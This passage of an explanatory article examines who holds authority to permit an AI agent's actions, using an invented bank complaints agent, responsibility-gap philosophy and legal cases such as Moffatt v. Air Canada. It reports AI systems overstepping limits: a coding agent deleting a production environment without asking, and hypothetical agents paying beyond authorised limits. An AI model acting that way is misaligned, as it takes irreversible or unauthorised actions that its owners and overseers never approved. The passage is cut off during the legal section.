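# The governance gap in autonomous systems: who holds authority over machine decisions

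## What it means to hold authority over a machine's decision

The governance gap in autonomous systems is an alleged gap in laws, technical standards and company rules, which critics argue seldom settle who has the right to let a machine make a particular decision. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and hospital delivery robots. One maker of these robots, Diligent Robotics, reports more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots. The newest examples are AI agents, which run on a language model, plan steps towards a goal and act through software tools such as a payment system. Existing rules usually settle who must manage the risks of an autonomous system and who may have to pay for damage. The dispute is over whether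 they also settle who may permit the act itself. It is difficult to resolve partly because ordinary speech does not clearly distinguish authority, control, responsibility and liability.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle complaints and lets it pay compensation of up to €200 per payment and €2,000 a day. A customer complains about a foreign-exchange fee, and the agent classifies the fee as an error and sends her €150. The fee was correct, so the bank owed her nothing. Neither limit stops the payment, because the limits restrict only how much the agent can pay and don't check whether the customer is right.

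The head of complaints may have authorised the agent to do this by signing a paper with the two figures on it. Or a contractor may have typed 200 into a settings page because the software required a number, or the figure may have come with the product and nobody at the bank looked at it. The bank loses €150 in each case, so an inquiry that starts from the loss may not find anyone who gave permission.

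The bank is invented, but the arrangement is plausible. In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, expects AI to "recommend actions, initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters". The phrase does not specify who agrees the parameters.

### Autonomy in means and in ends

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system but sets no threshold. Article 3 refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12 explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to run without human intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the level as the designer's choice and separates autonomy from agency, which has more to do with what an agent can change in its surroundings. An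 agent that could move money but had to ask before every payment would have plenty of agency but little autonomy. A bank using this agent could make it more autonomous by removing the approval step, without changing the model.

The literature disagrees about what "full autonomy", the top of the scale, means. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI's ability to make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reserves the term for the point at which the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, loses control. The bank's agent is fully autonomous by the first definition, since nobody approves the €150, but falls well short of the second as long as the bank can narrow the agent's limits or switch it off.

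*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) makes a distinction that is more useful for questions of authority, between autonomy in means (solution autonomy) and autonomy in ends (goal autonomy). The paper ascribes "functional agency" to a system that can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A self-driving car qualifies because it models how steering and braking alter its position and adjusts to the road, while a thermostat does not because its thresholds are fixed and it cannot adapt. Functional agency in this sense is autonomy in means. A system would need autonomy in ends, a stronger condition, to generate its own goals.

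Reed and colleagues use the distinction to divide roles, so that only the human user has goal autonomy and the user grants the agent solution autonomy. The bank wants complaints settled fairly and quickly, and the agent works out whether to do that with an explanation, an apology or a payment.

*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, defining agentic systems as capable of formulating goals themselves. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, suggests why both descriptions can seem right. In its scheme, the human owns the goal at every level of autonomy. As autonomy increases, the agent takes over first executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking the goal into parts, and, at the top two levels, interpreting the goal. An agent that interprets "fairly" has not chosen its own goal, but it determines much of what the goal means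 in practice. If it treats any plausible complaint as a reason to pay, the €150 follows from a compensation policy that nobody at the bank adopted. Reed and colleagues add that an agent from an outside developer may have a very different tolerance for risk from its user's, and that the user cannot easily detect or correct the difference. The bank still owns the goal, but perhaps has less control over it than the phrase "goal autonomy" suggests.

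### The right to decide and the power to act

Decision authority is the recognised right to decide whether a machine may take a kind of action, and within what limits. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) stresses that this authority attaches to particular actions, so someone may be allowed to propose but not to approve, or to stop but not to redirect. Having authority is also separate from being right. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) observes that evidence may support an action without giving a system permission to take it, and that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. If someone with the right to do so set the bank's limits, the €150 payment was authorised even though it was mistaken, and a €350 refund would be unauthorised even if the customer was clearly entitled to it. Better accuracy would have prevented the mistake, but it would not determine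 how much the agent may pay.

Effective authority is the actual ability to make an action happen, whether or not anyone granted the right to do so. Economists noticed the difference in human organisations long before AI agents existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, started from Herbert Simon's definition of authority as the right to select actions affecting an organisation, and separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows, she takes her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average,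 where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before she deducts the cost of informing herself, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term covers the cases in which she keeps the right to decide and he decides.

Suppose the bank sends every payment above €200 to an employee, with the agent's recommendation attached. Suppose also, using invented figures, that she has time to investigate one case in ten properly and that the agent produces a usable recommendation in nine cases out of ten. The agent's choice then prevails in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, although she signs off on every one. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates, and a complaints desk is likely to have both. Their reasons for also handing over the formal right to decide apply less well to software. They argue that delegation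 gives a subordinate more incentive to gather information and makes the job more attractive, but a program needs neither inducement, so the bank would mostly gain the employee's time.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI that only advises. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, an employee who sees a choice between €250 and €300 may not think of paying nothing.

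Technical access is a cruder route to effective authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, points out that a system's access may exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. If the €200 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, and the payment system accepts any sum under the agent's credentials, the agent can pay €20,000 even though it is authorised to pay only €200.

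*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint by staff at a security company, defines authority purely as the power to change which outcomes are reachable, not as a right. Authority in this sense "does not imply legitimacy". The paper distinguishes between the proposal of an action, its approval, the command, the attempt and the event itself. For example, a fraud filter can reject a payment that has every approval, and a payment that nobody approved can go through.

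Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, finds a similar split inside companies between the authority set out in documents and the authority people exercise in practice. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who separated the right to issue a command from the probability that anyone obeys it. In one of Shariff's cases, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. People use their judgment where such a rule falls short. A treasurer knows whom to ask when the head is away, and might question two $490 invoices from the same supplier on the same day. Shariff argues that the mismatch between documents and practice existed before AI agents, which remove the human judgment that had compensated for it unnoticed. This is plausible but untested, because Shariff proposes a way to measure the mismatch but has not yet run the pilot.

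Responsibility, accountability and liability concern what follows once the act has happened. Responsibility means that the act is properly attributable to someone, accountability that someone has to explain it, and liability that someone has to pay or face a sanction. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) uses the terms differently. It places answerability, blame and liability together under accountability, and lets "responsible" cover both being in charge and being the cause, so that a machine can be responsible for an outcome without being able to answer for it. The narrower senses suit the bank better. The €150 payment to the customer is most naturally attributed to the bank, which makes the bank responsible for it. The head of complaints may have to explain it to the auditors, and is in that sense accountable. Liability would arise if the regulator fined the bank for weak controls, or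 if a contract obliged the software supplier to refund the money. An auditor could establish all of this and still not know who let the agent pay.

### From the developer to the customer

The bank probably did not build its agent. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more firms adapt it to a particular use, a professional user such as a bank uses it, and a recipient experiences the result without having helped produce it. No one in this chain has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows the model's identified failure modes but not how the bank will use it, while the bank knows what complaints it receives but may not know about the failure modes.

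The term "deployer" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, following what they describe as industry usage. The AI Act uses it for the party "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity, so under the Act the deployer is the bank.

| In the bank example | Term in Reed and colleagues | Term in the EU AI Act |
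|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the language model | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Company that builds the complaints agent on it | Deployer | Provider of the AI system (also "downstream provider") |
| The bank | User | Deployer |
| The customer | Recipient | Affected person |

A bank that commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer under the Act. The customer is neither, though a system's use may affect people other than the deployer (*Recital 13 Deployer*, ai-act-law.eu).

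Yesiltuna (2026) traced the history of the Act's term and found that the European Commission's proposal used "user", which the Parliament's amendments replaced with "deployer", leaving the rest of the definition nearly unchanged. The reasons given in the legislative record are that the AI community says "deployer" and that "user" would clash with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Yesiltuna considers this explanation incomplete, since the GDPR's provisions never mention a "user", and the appeal to the AI community is hard to reconcile with the industry usage that Reed and colleagues report. Still, legal duties in the EU now depend on the Act's term, so the bank is the deployer, even if a given paper calls it something else.

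The phrase about authority remained in the text after the negotiations. It identifies the organisation under whose authority the system runs, but not who within that organisation, or at its supplier, is allowed to let the agent pay a customer.

### The claim and the questions that test it

In its strongest form, the critics' thesis is that rules for human staff could leave permission implicit because the people who carried out a task also controlled how they did it, and the law could hold them responsible for what they controlled. Under solution autonomy, the critics argue, the system chooses each act. The firm keeps its liability and its duties to manage risk and keep records, but the terms on which the system may choose may be recorded only as a value in a settings file. The rules then identify someone to bear the €150 but no one who had the right to allow it. *Data Governance for Generative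 and Agentic AI* (2026) goes furthest. The lawyer among its writers concludes that acting systems hold an authority "the law has not yet defined and cannot yet reach".

Other critics locate the governance gap elsewhere. Shariff places it inside the firm, which lacks a shared, traceable account of who may do what. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) places it between documents and software, since standards specify what a firm must control but not how to enforce it. *ARC* attributes the gap to a confusion of capability with permission, and claims that no existing framework has made the difference operational. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because Aghion and Tirole modelled the gap between the right to decide and actual control in 1997, and computer scientists have long specified permissions in the access-control literature on which Wu and colleagues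 draw. *ARC*'s narrower complaint, about permission for a specific robot under given conditions and with a given group of patients, may still hold. These accounts of the gap also need different evidence. A bank whose board has approved a written mandate for the agent has met Shariff's complaint, but its payment software may still not enforce that mandate.

*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no identifiable governance mechanism, or too little information to tell, for 20 of the 67 care systems in its technically conservative category and 1 of the 14 in the next. The review warns that safeguards may exist without being reported. These figures do not show the gap widening as machines do more, although 14 systems is a small sample. The review's practical questions are more telling: who can halt the robot, who can undo a step it took on its own, who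 interprets an alert it passes on, and who examines the episode later.

Five questions of this kind can test any rule or design. In these questions, "may" means having the right to do something, and "can" means being able to do it in practice.

1. **Who may permit this kind of action?** At the bank, this would be an identifiable person or body with the right to let software pay compensation at all.
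2. **Within what limits?** The bank's limits concern amounts only. The daily cap would let through thirteen mistaken payments of €150 and refuse the fourteenth. A limit on grounds, such as a confirmed error in the bank's records, might have caught the first.
3. **Who can stop it?** The answer has to be someone on duty who knows that a payment is about to leave and has the means to hold it back.
4. **Who can change the limits?** If a supplier's update can turn 200 into 500, the supplier has effective authority over the bank's money, whatever the bank's policy provides.
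5. **Who answers afterwards?** This covers both the person who must explain the €150 and the party that must bear any cost or sanction, who need not be the same.

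## How the gap has been described, and whether it exists

Philosophers were debating who is responsible for a machine's acts long before anyone gave language models tasks such as paying refunds. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous machine causes harm and it would be unfair to blame anyone. The thesis about authority is a different claim, because it concerns who had the right to permit the act. An objection can therefore refute one claim without affecting the other.

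### Control, foresight and blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the term for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it describes what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. This applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. An owner who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since nobody expects it to.

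Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. Nor was the delay a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

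1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for acts that they could neither control nor foresee.
2. Machines that learn in use increasingly act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can control or foresee.
3. Human supervision cannot always make up for this, because some machines are too fast, have better information than the operator, or work where no expert is available.
4. Society will not give these machines up.
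5. There will therefore be more and more acts for which nobody is justly responsible.

The second premise fits the bank's complaints agent less well than the lift. If the agent's language model stays fixed after training, it doesn't learn from the complaints it handles. But Matthias also makes a weaker point that applies to any neural network: people cannot directly read what the network has learned and have to infer it from tests. The bank could have tested the agent on a thousand complaints about foreign-exchange fees and still not have foreseen the mistaken €150.

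Matthias sets two matters aside in footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He also remarks, about a lung cancer diagnosis program with known limitations, that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology. Both footnotes concern decisions people make before the machine acts, which the argument from lost control doesn't cover. Most of the later objections start from those decisions.

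In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons and drew a harsher conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks who could be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon really chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Trying the machine itself would be pointless, in Sparrow's view, because punishment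 requires a capacity to suffer that people would find morally compelling.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Unlike Matthias, he also needs the premise that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons.

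Sparrow's conclusion applies only to machines whose reasons and ends are in some sense their own, though, which is close to autonomy in ends. He exempted the autonomous weapons of his day, which he considered comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The bank's agent has autonomy only in means, so the comparison with long-range weapons suits it better, and on that comparison the person who put it to work remains responsible for the €150. But the comparison also assumes that an officer gave the order to fire. In the version where the €200 limit came with the product and nobody at the bank looked at it, it is hard to say who gave the equivalent order.

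### What exactly goes missing

Later writers distinguished between kinds of control. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) separates causal control over what a system can do from epistemic control over how it comes to do it. Engineers who give a driverless car the ability to overtake exercise causal control, and they also have epistemic control if they understand how the car will use that ability. The bank has kept much of its causal control, since it can take away the agent's access to payments, but it may be unable to explain why the agent mistook a correct fee for an error.

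Conventional safety engineering depends on both kinds. An inspector examines the first vehicle of a type and infers that the thousandth will behave the same way. This inference fails if each copy keeps learning after delivery, and engineers may not be able to tell a design error from a learning error. Porter and colleagues accept that any delegation opens some gap, because a human delegate can also act against the delegator's wishes, but they hold that people who took too little care to find out what might happen still deserve blame.

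*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the design stage and identifies three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The responsibility gap arises when people help cause an outcome without the kind of control that would justify blaming them. The liability gap is the risk that an injured person bears the loss because the law does not pass it to a manufacturer, operator or user. All three result from unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

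The semantic gap matters most for authority. Burton and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and could get round it by breaking the rules and crossing a solid line. A human driver would make that judgment on the spot, but with a driverless car somebody has to make it beforehand or leave it to the software. The paper recommends reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A team with technical and practical knowledge judges difficult cases, compares the judgments with its principles, and revises either until the two are consistent. This should give the designers more understanding and control, but not the right to decide that a car may break a traffic rule, however good their reasons. Burton and colleagues would ideally have regulators oversee the process, which would help to supply that right.

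In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that most of this debate concerns blame, which is only one form of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps, which the bank example can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | What it could mean for the complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent still paid a customer whom the bank owed nothing |
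| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The employee on the telephone cannot tell the customer why her fee counted as an error |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to a public forum | This arises if a benefits office uses the same agent, and the supplier will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The team that configures the agent thinks that checking the grounds for refunds is somebody else's job |

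On this account, the culpability gap existed before learning machines. Large organisations already had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them is a fair target for blame. AI increases the number of contributors. In the paper's example of automated driving, they include the driver, the car manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data feeds the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. AI also makes the process more opaque, so it is harder to show that any of these people intended or could have foreseen the result. A bank that buys its agent through a supply chain has both problems even if no system in the chain keeps learning once it is in use.

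The public accountability gap comes closest to the thesis about authority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw here on research into government offices, where officials who dealt directly with citizens used to have wide discretion. Digital systems restricted that discretion, and much of it passed to the IT experts who turned legislation into software and the analysts who handled the data. Some of them work for private contractors, who are not politically accountable. So a contractor may settle a point that the legislature left to an official, much as a contractor at the bank may settle the compensation limit by typing 200.

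### From responsibility to authority

People usually ask about responsibility when something has gone wrong and they want what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls "a retrospective account of what happened". Authority has to exist before the act, and a question about it makes sense even if nothing ever goes wrong. The argument for an authority gap therefore needs its own premises:

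1. Before an autonomous system can properly take a kind of action, someone with the right to do so has to permit that kind of action and set its limits.
2. Rules about responsibility and liability determine who answers for an act, who explains it and who pays.
3. These rules can give a complete answer in a case where nobody with the right to permit the action ever did so.
4. Settling responsibility therefore does not settle authority.

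The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the bank example illustrates. Suppose that only the complaints committee may approve automatic refunds and that it never discussed them, but a contractor switched them on because the software offered the option. The bank can still be liable for everything the agent does, and can accept that liability without argument. It is then fully liable for a decision that the contractor had no authority to make and the committee never made.

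There can also be a culpability gap, in Matthias's sense, without a gap in authority, because a mistaken payment can still be an authorised one. If the committee approved the scheme after careful tests, and no test would have revealed the mistake, there may be nobody to blame for the €150.

Responsibility, like authority, can concern the future. Porter and colleagues recognise prospective responsibility, an obligation to bring about a state of affairs such as safety, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's scheme includes active responsibility. But a duty to prevent harm is different from a right to permit an action. An engineer may have a duty to make the agent's payments accurate without any right to decide how much of the bank's money it may give away. In a badly run firm, people with such a duty may be unable to get a decision from those who have the right to make it.

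*Autonomous Killer Drones* argues directly from responsibility to authority. It assumes that only subjects capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. Drones seem to lack that capability, so it concludes that nobody should entrust them with decisions about life and death. This limit on what anyone may permit applies before a drone is used, whether or not a court could later find someone to punish. The principle does not identify which person may decide, since nearly every adult is capable of responsibility, and it may not apply to less serious matters such as a bank refund. Those who accept it would therefore still need rules about who holds authority in a given organisation.

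### The case against a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter on whether AI faces a responsibility gap, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. On the second point, bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that an accident for which nobody is to blame is not a moral problem if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person affected, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

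This is a good answer to the view that every harm must have a guilty party. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for a system whose behaviour emerges from several firms' contributions. The argument is even weaker against the authority version of the gap, because someone has to set the tolerated rate of failure, and Simpson and Müller's conditions describe a fair rate without establishing who decides it.

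Porter contributed to both the 2018 and 2019 papers, but her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), gives less support to the idea of a gap. She accepts Matthias's premise that people sometimes lack control and knowledge of what a machine does, but denies that responsibility always requires control and knowledge at the moment of harm. In one of her cases, a lifting robot in a care home adapts its pressure to each resident. A resident expresses a preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders. Nobody foresaw this, but people did decide to delegate the lifting to a robot. Porter attributes the harm both to those who delegated the task on the spot and to those who designed, constrained and approved the robot for it.

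Her account distinguishes attributing a harm to someone from blaming them for it. The delegators deserve blame if they were negligent, or if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and had no purpose good enough to justify imposing it. Careful people with a good purpose can therefore sometimes be responsible for a harm without being blameworthy. In those cases a narrow version of Matthias's gap remains, though her account restores most of what he thought was missing. The argument depends on the claim that a decision to delegate can substitute for control over the result. This seems more plausible for a care home that chose its robot than for an employee who inherited one.

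Porter's method does not address the authority version of the gap, because it identifies who delegated, and a person can delegate without having the right to. The contractor who switched on the bank's refunds becomes responsible by making that decision, even though he had no right to make it.

Military writers have tried to answer Sparrow by appealing to rank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for autonomous robots in advance. Both proposals would make someone answerable for the deaths, but Sparrow could repeat his objection that it is unfair to punish an officer for what she did not control. That objection is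 weaker against the second proposal, because the officer has agreed to take responsibility.

Both also rely on authority to settle who is responsible. Schulzke's answer depends on a chain of command that already determines who may order what, which armies generally have and a complaints department may not. A blank cheque is worse as a model of authority, because it makes one person answer for everything the machine does without limiting what it may do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further than either and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Even if that is right, an army would still have to decide who may deploy them and against which targets.

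Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, concedes that no human may be blameworthy when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for it because their agency has a special connection with the systems they develop. He prefers this to creating a legal scheme of liability, inventing a new theory of responsibility, blaming the machine or enforcing professional standards, all of which he regards as ways of working around the problem. His position accepts that the responsibility gap exists but makes it less damaging, because victims would have someone who owes them a response, though not someone who deserves punishment. It does not help with the question of authority. If the developer of the bank's agent accepts responsibility for the €150, that does not entitle him to spend the bank's money.

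The objection that matters most in practice is that "the machine decided" is usually a misdescription. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers in the Kantian tradition use the word for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. Confusing the two meanings makes a program seem responsible for its actions and obscures the role of the people who chose its objectives, set its permissions and decided where to deploy it.

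Medsker and Virmani's main illustration is an outage at Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, which they recount from an incident database and a company blog. The coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been broader than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani object that this made a human answerable for "a failure that no human could have prevented", a case of what M. C. Elish named the moral crumple zone. Their objection fits poorly with their own argument, because somebody could have narrowed the permissions beforehand, even if nobody could have stepped in once the deletion had started.

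This leaves little support for the idea that nobody was responsible because the system decided. The claim that there is a gap in authority holds up better. Amazon required two people to approve certain changes, but it had designed that rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents. If the account is accurate, people made every choice that led to the deletion, but probably none of them chose to let an agent delete a production environment. Medsker and Virmani therefore want to build the authority to refuse an action into the system itself, because a policy document cannot stop an agent.

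A sceptic about authority can still reply that silence is a decision. The bank owns the money, so it has the right to let software pay it out, and if its board sets no limit, it has accepted the supplier's. This may be enough for the customer, who only needs to know that the payment is the bank's. But if silence counts as permission, a limit of €200 and no limit are equally authorised, and the bank could never find that its agent had exceeded its authority. The reply does establish that the gap, where there is one, tends to lie inside the organisation. Critics who speak as though nobody had the right to decide are exaggerating, because usually somebody had it but did not use it or did not know that a decision was needed.

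### What a panel of practitioners thought

The same disagreement appears among people who manage or advise on these systems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025), produced with Boston Consulting Group, asked an international panel of academics and practitioners to react to the statement that holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions "requires new management approaches". Of the panel, 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% objected. (The 1,221 responses that the article mentions come from a separate survey of executives.)

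These figures record opinion and do not show that existing management fails. The article introduced the question with a reference to "the apparent governance gap". The question's wording also mixes two issues. Several panellists objected to the suggestion that software could be held accountable at all, but someone who objects to that could still think managers need new methods.

The reasons are more useful than the percentages. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, who strongly disagreed, thinks calls for new models help firms avoid naming one accountable human: "True governance starts with a name, not a framework." Naming someone would establish who is accountable after an act, but not who has authority over the agent, because the bank could name its head of complaints without giving her any say over the agent's limits or any way to stop it.

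Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, argues that managers routinely delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict or control, and remain accountable by setting clear boundaries, watching outcomes and monitoring appropriately. If he is right, unpredictability alone creates neither a responsibility gap nor an authority gap, and autonomous systems do not make either inevitable. A firm that sets boundaries for its agents would have neither gap, but his argument does not show that firms have set them.

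On that point the two sides are closer than their votes suggest. Jai Ganesh of Harman International, on the majority side, wants firms to define each agent's role, including which decisions it may take and when it must escalate. MIT Sloan Management Review observes that human workers have such boundaries too, but theirs are implicit and depend on the judgment of manager and worker, while an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds. Dias considers this ordinary management and Ganesh considers it a departure, but both would presumably ask the bank who chose the €200 figure.

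## How the law attributes an AI system's acts to people and firms

A customer who sues the bank does not have to find out who chose the €200 figure. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or be sued, and a person or firm must bear the legal consequences of what it does. The law has several established ways of deciding which one. A court can treat the bank's agent as a tool or, by analogy, as a representative. It can find that the bank made a contract through the agent, that somebody was careless in building or using it, or that somebody sold a defective product. Regulators such as data protection authorities enforce further duties. Most of these approaches make the bank responsible, and few require proof of who at the bank let the agent pay.

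### Tools and representatives

The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada would not pay the refund.

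Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money.

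The tribunal awarded damages of $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and the bereavement rate. Air Canada therefore bore the cost of a refund policy it had never adopted.

In a post to a lawyers' mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The criticism seems fair, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the finding of carelessness rested mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. The decision shows that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence, but it gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

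Suppose the bank's agent had told the customer that the bank refunds foreign-exchange fees, and she had run up €150 in fees on holiday as a result. By the tribunal's reasoning, the bank would probably owe her the €150, even if nobody at the bank had authorized the agent to say this.

The comparison with a human representative is more relevant to authority, because agency law has rules on it. In general, a representative can commit a firm if she acts within the authority it gave her (actual authority) or within the authority that its conduct led the other party to believe she had (apparent authority). A bank clerk with a €200 limit who offers a customer €350 lacks actual authority but may have apparent authority. The bank may then have to pay the customer, and it can take the matter up with the clerk for breaking her instructions.

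This analogy works reasonably well between the bank and the customer, but not between the bank and its software, which never agreed to any instructions, owes the bank no duties and cannot compensate it. When a clerk makes an offer, agency law can settle both whether the bank must pay and whether she was entitled to make the offer. A court has much less reason to decide the second question for an AI agent, since there is nobody to sue for exceeding the limit.

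### Contracts that nobody reviewed

An agent that offers €150 to close a complaint may also be making a contract. Contracts traditionally depend on what the parties intend, and intent is hard to find behind an offer that no person saw. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting to address such doubts. A model law is a template that has no force in a country until its legislature enacts it.

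Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the outcome was unexpected.

UNCITRAL's accompanying guide lists factors that can identify this user, including who deploys the system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits from the action. Even if the supplier set the €200 limit, which is one of those parameters, the offer would almost certainly still be the bank's, because the bank deployed the agent and benefits when the agent settles a complaint. The user need not know about each operation the system carries out.

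Attribution in this sense only identifies the person behind an action. Other law determines whether that person is liable, and Article 7 leaves the law of agency in place.

Article 8, an optional provision, allows a party to disown its system's action if the party could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. If the bank's agent offered €20,000 over a €15 fee, both conditions would probably hold and the customer could not enforce the offer.

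The bank would find it harder to escape an offer of €350. Nobody authorised the offer, because it exceeds the agent's limit, but a bank can reasonably expect an agent to exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions. The customer may also see nothing strange in the sum. She could probably hold the bank to the offer. The outcome depends on what each side could expect, and the bank's internal permissions matter only as far as they affect those expectations.

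### Carelessness and defective products

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English private law applies to harm from AI, having consulted on a draft in January. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), its central conclusion is that existing law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. The statement does not bind the courts, although Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive.

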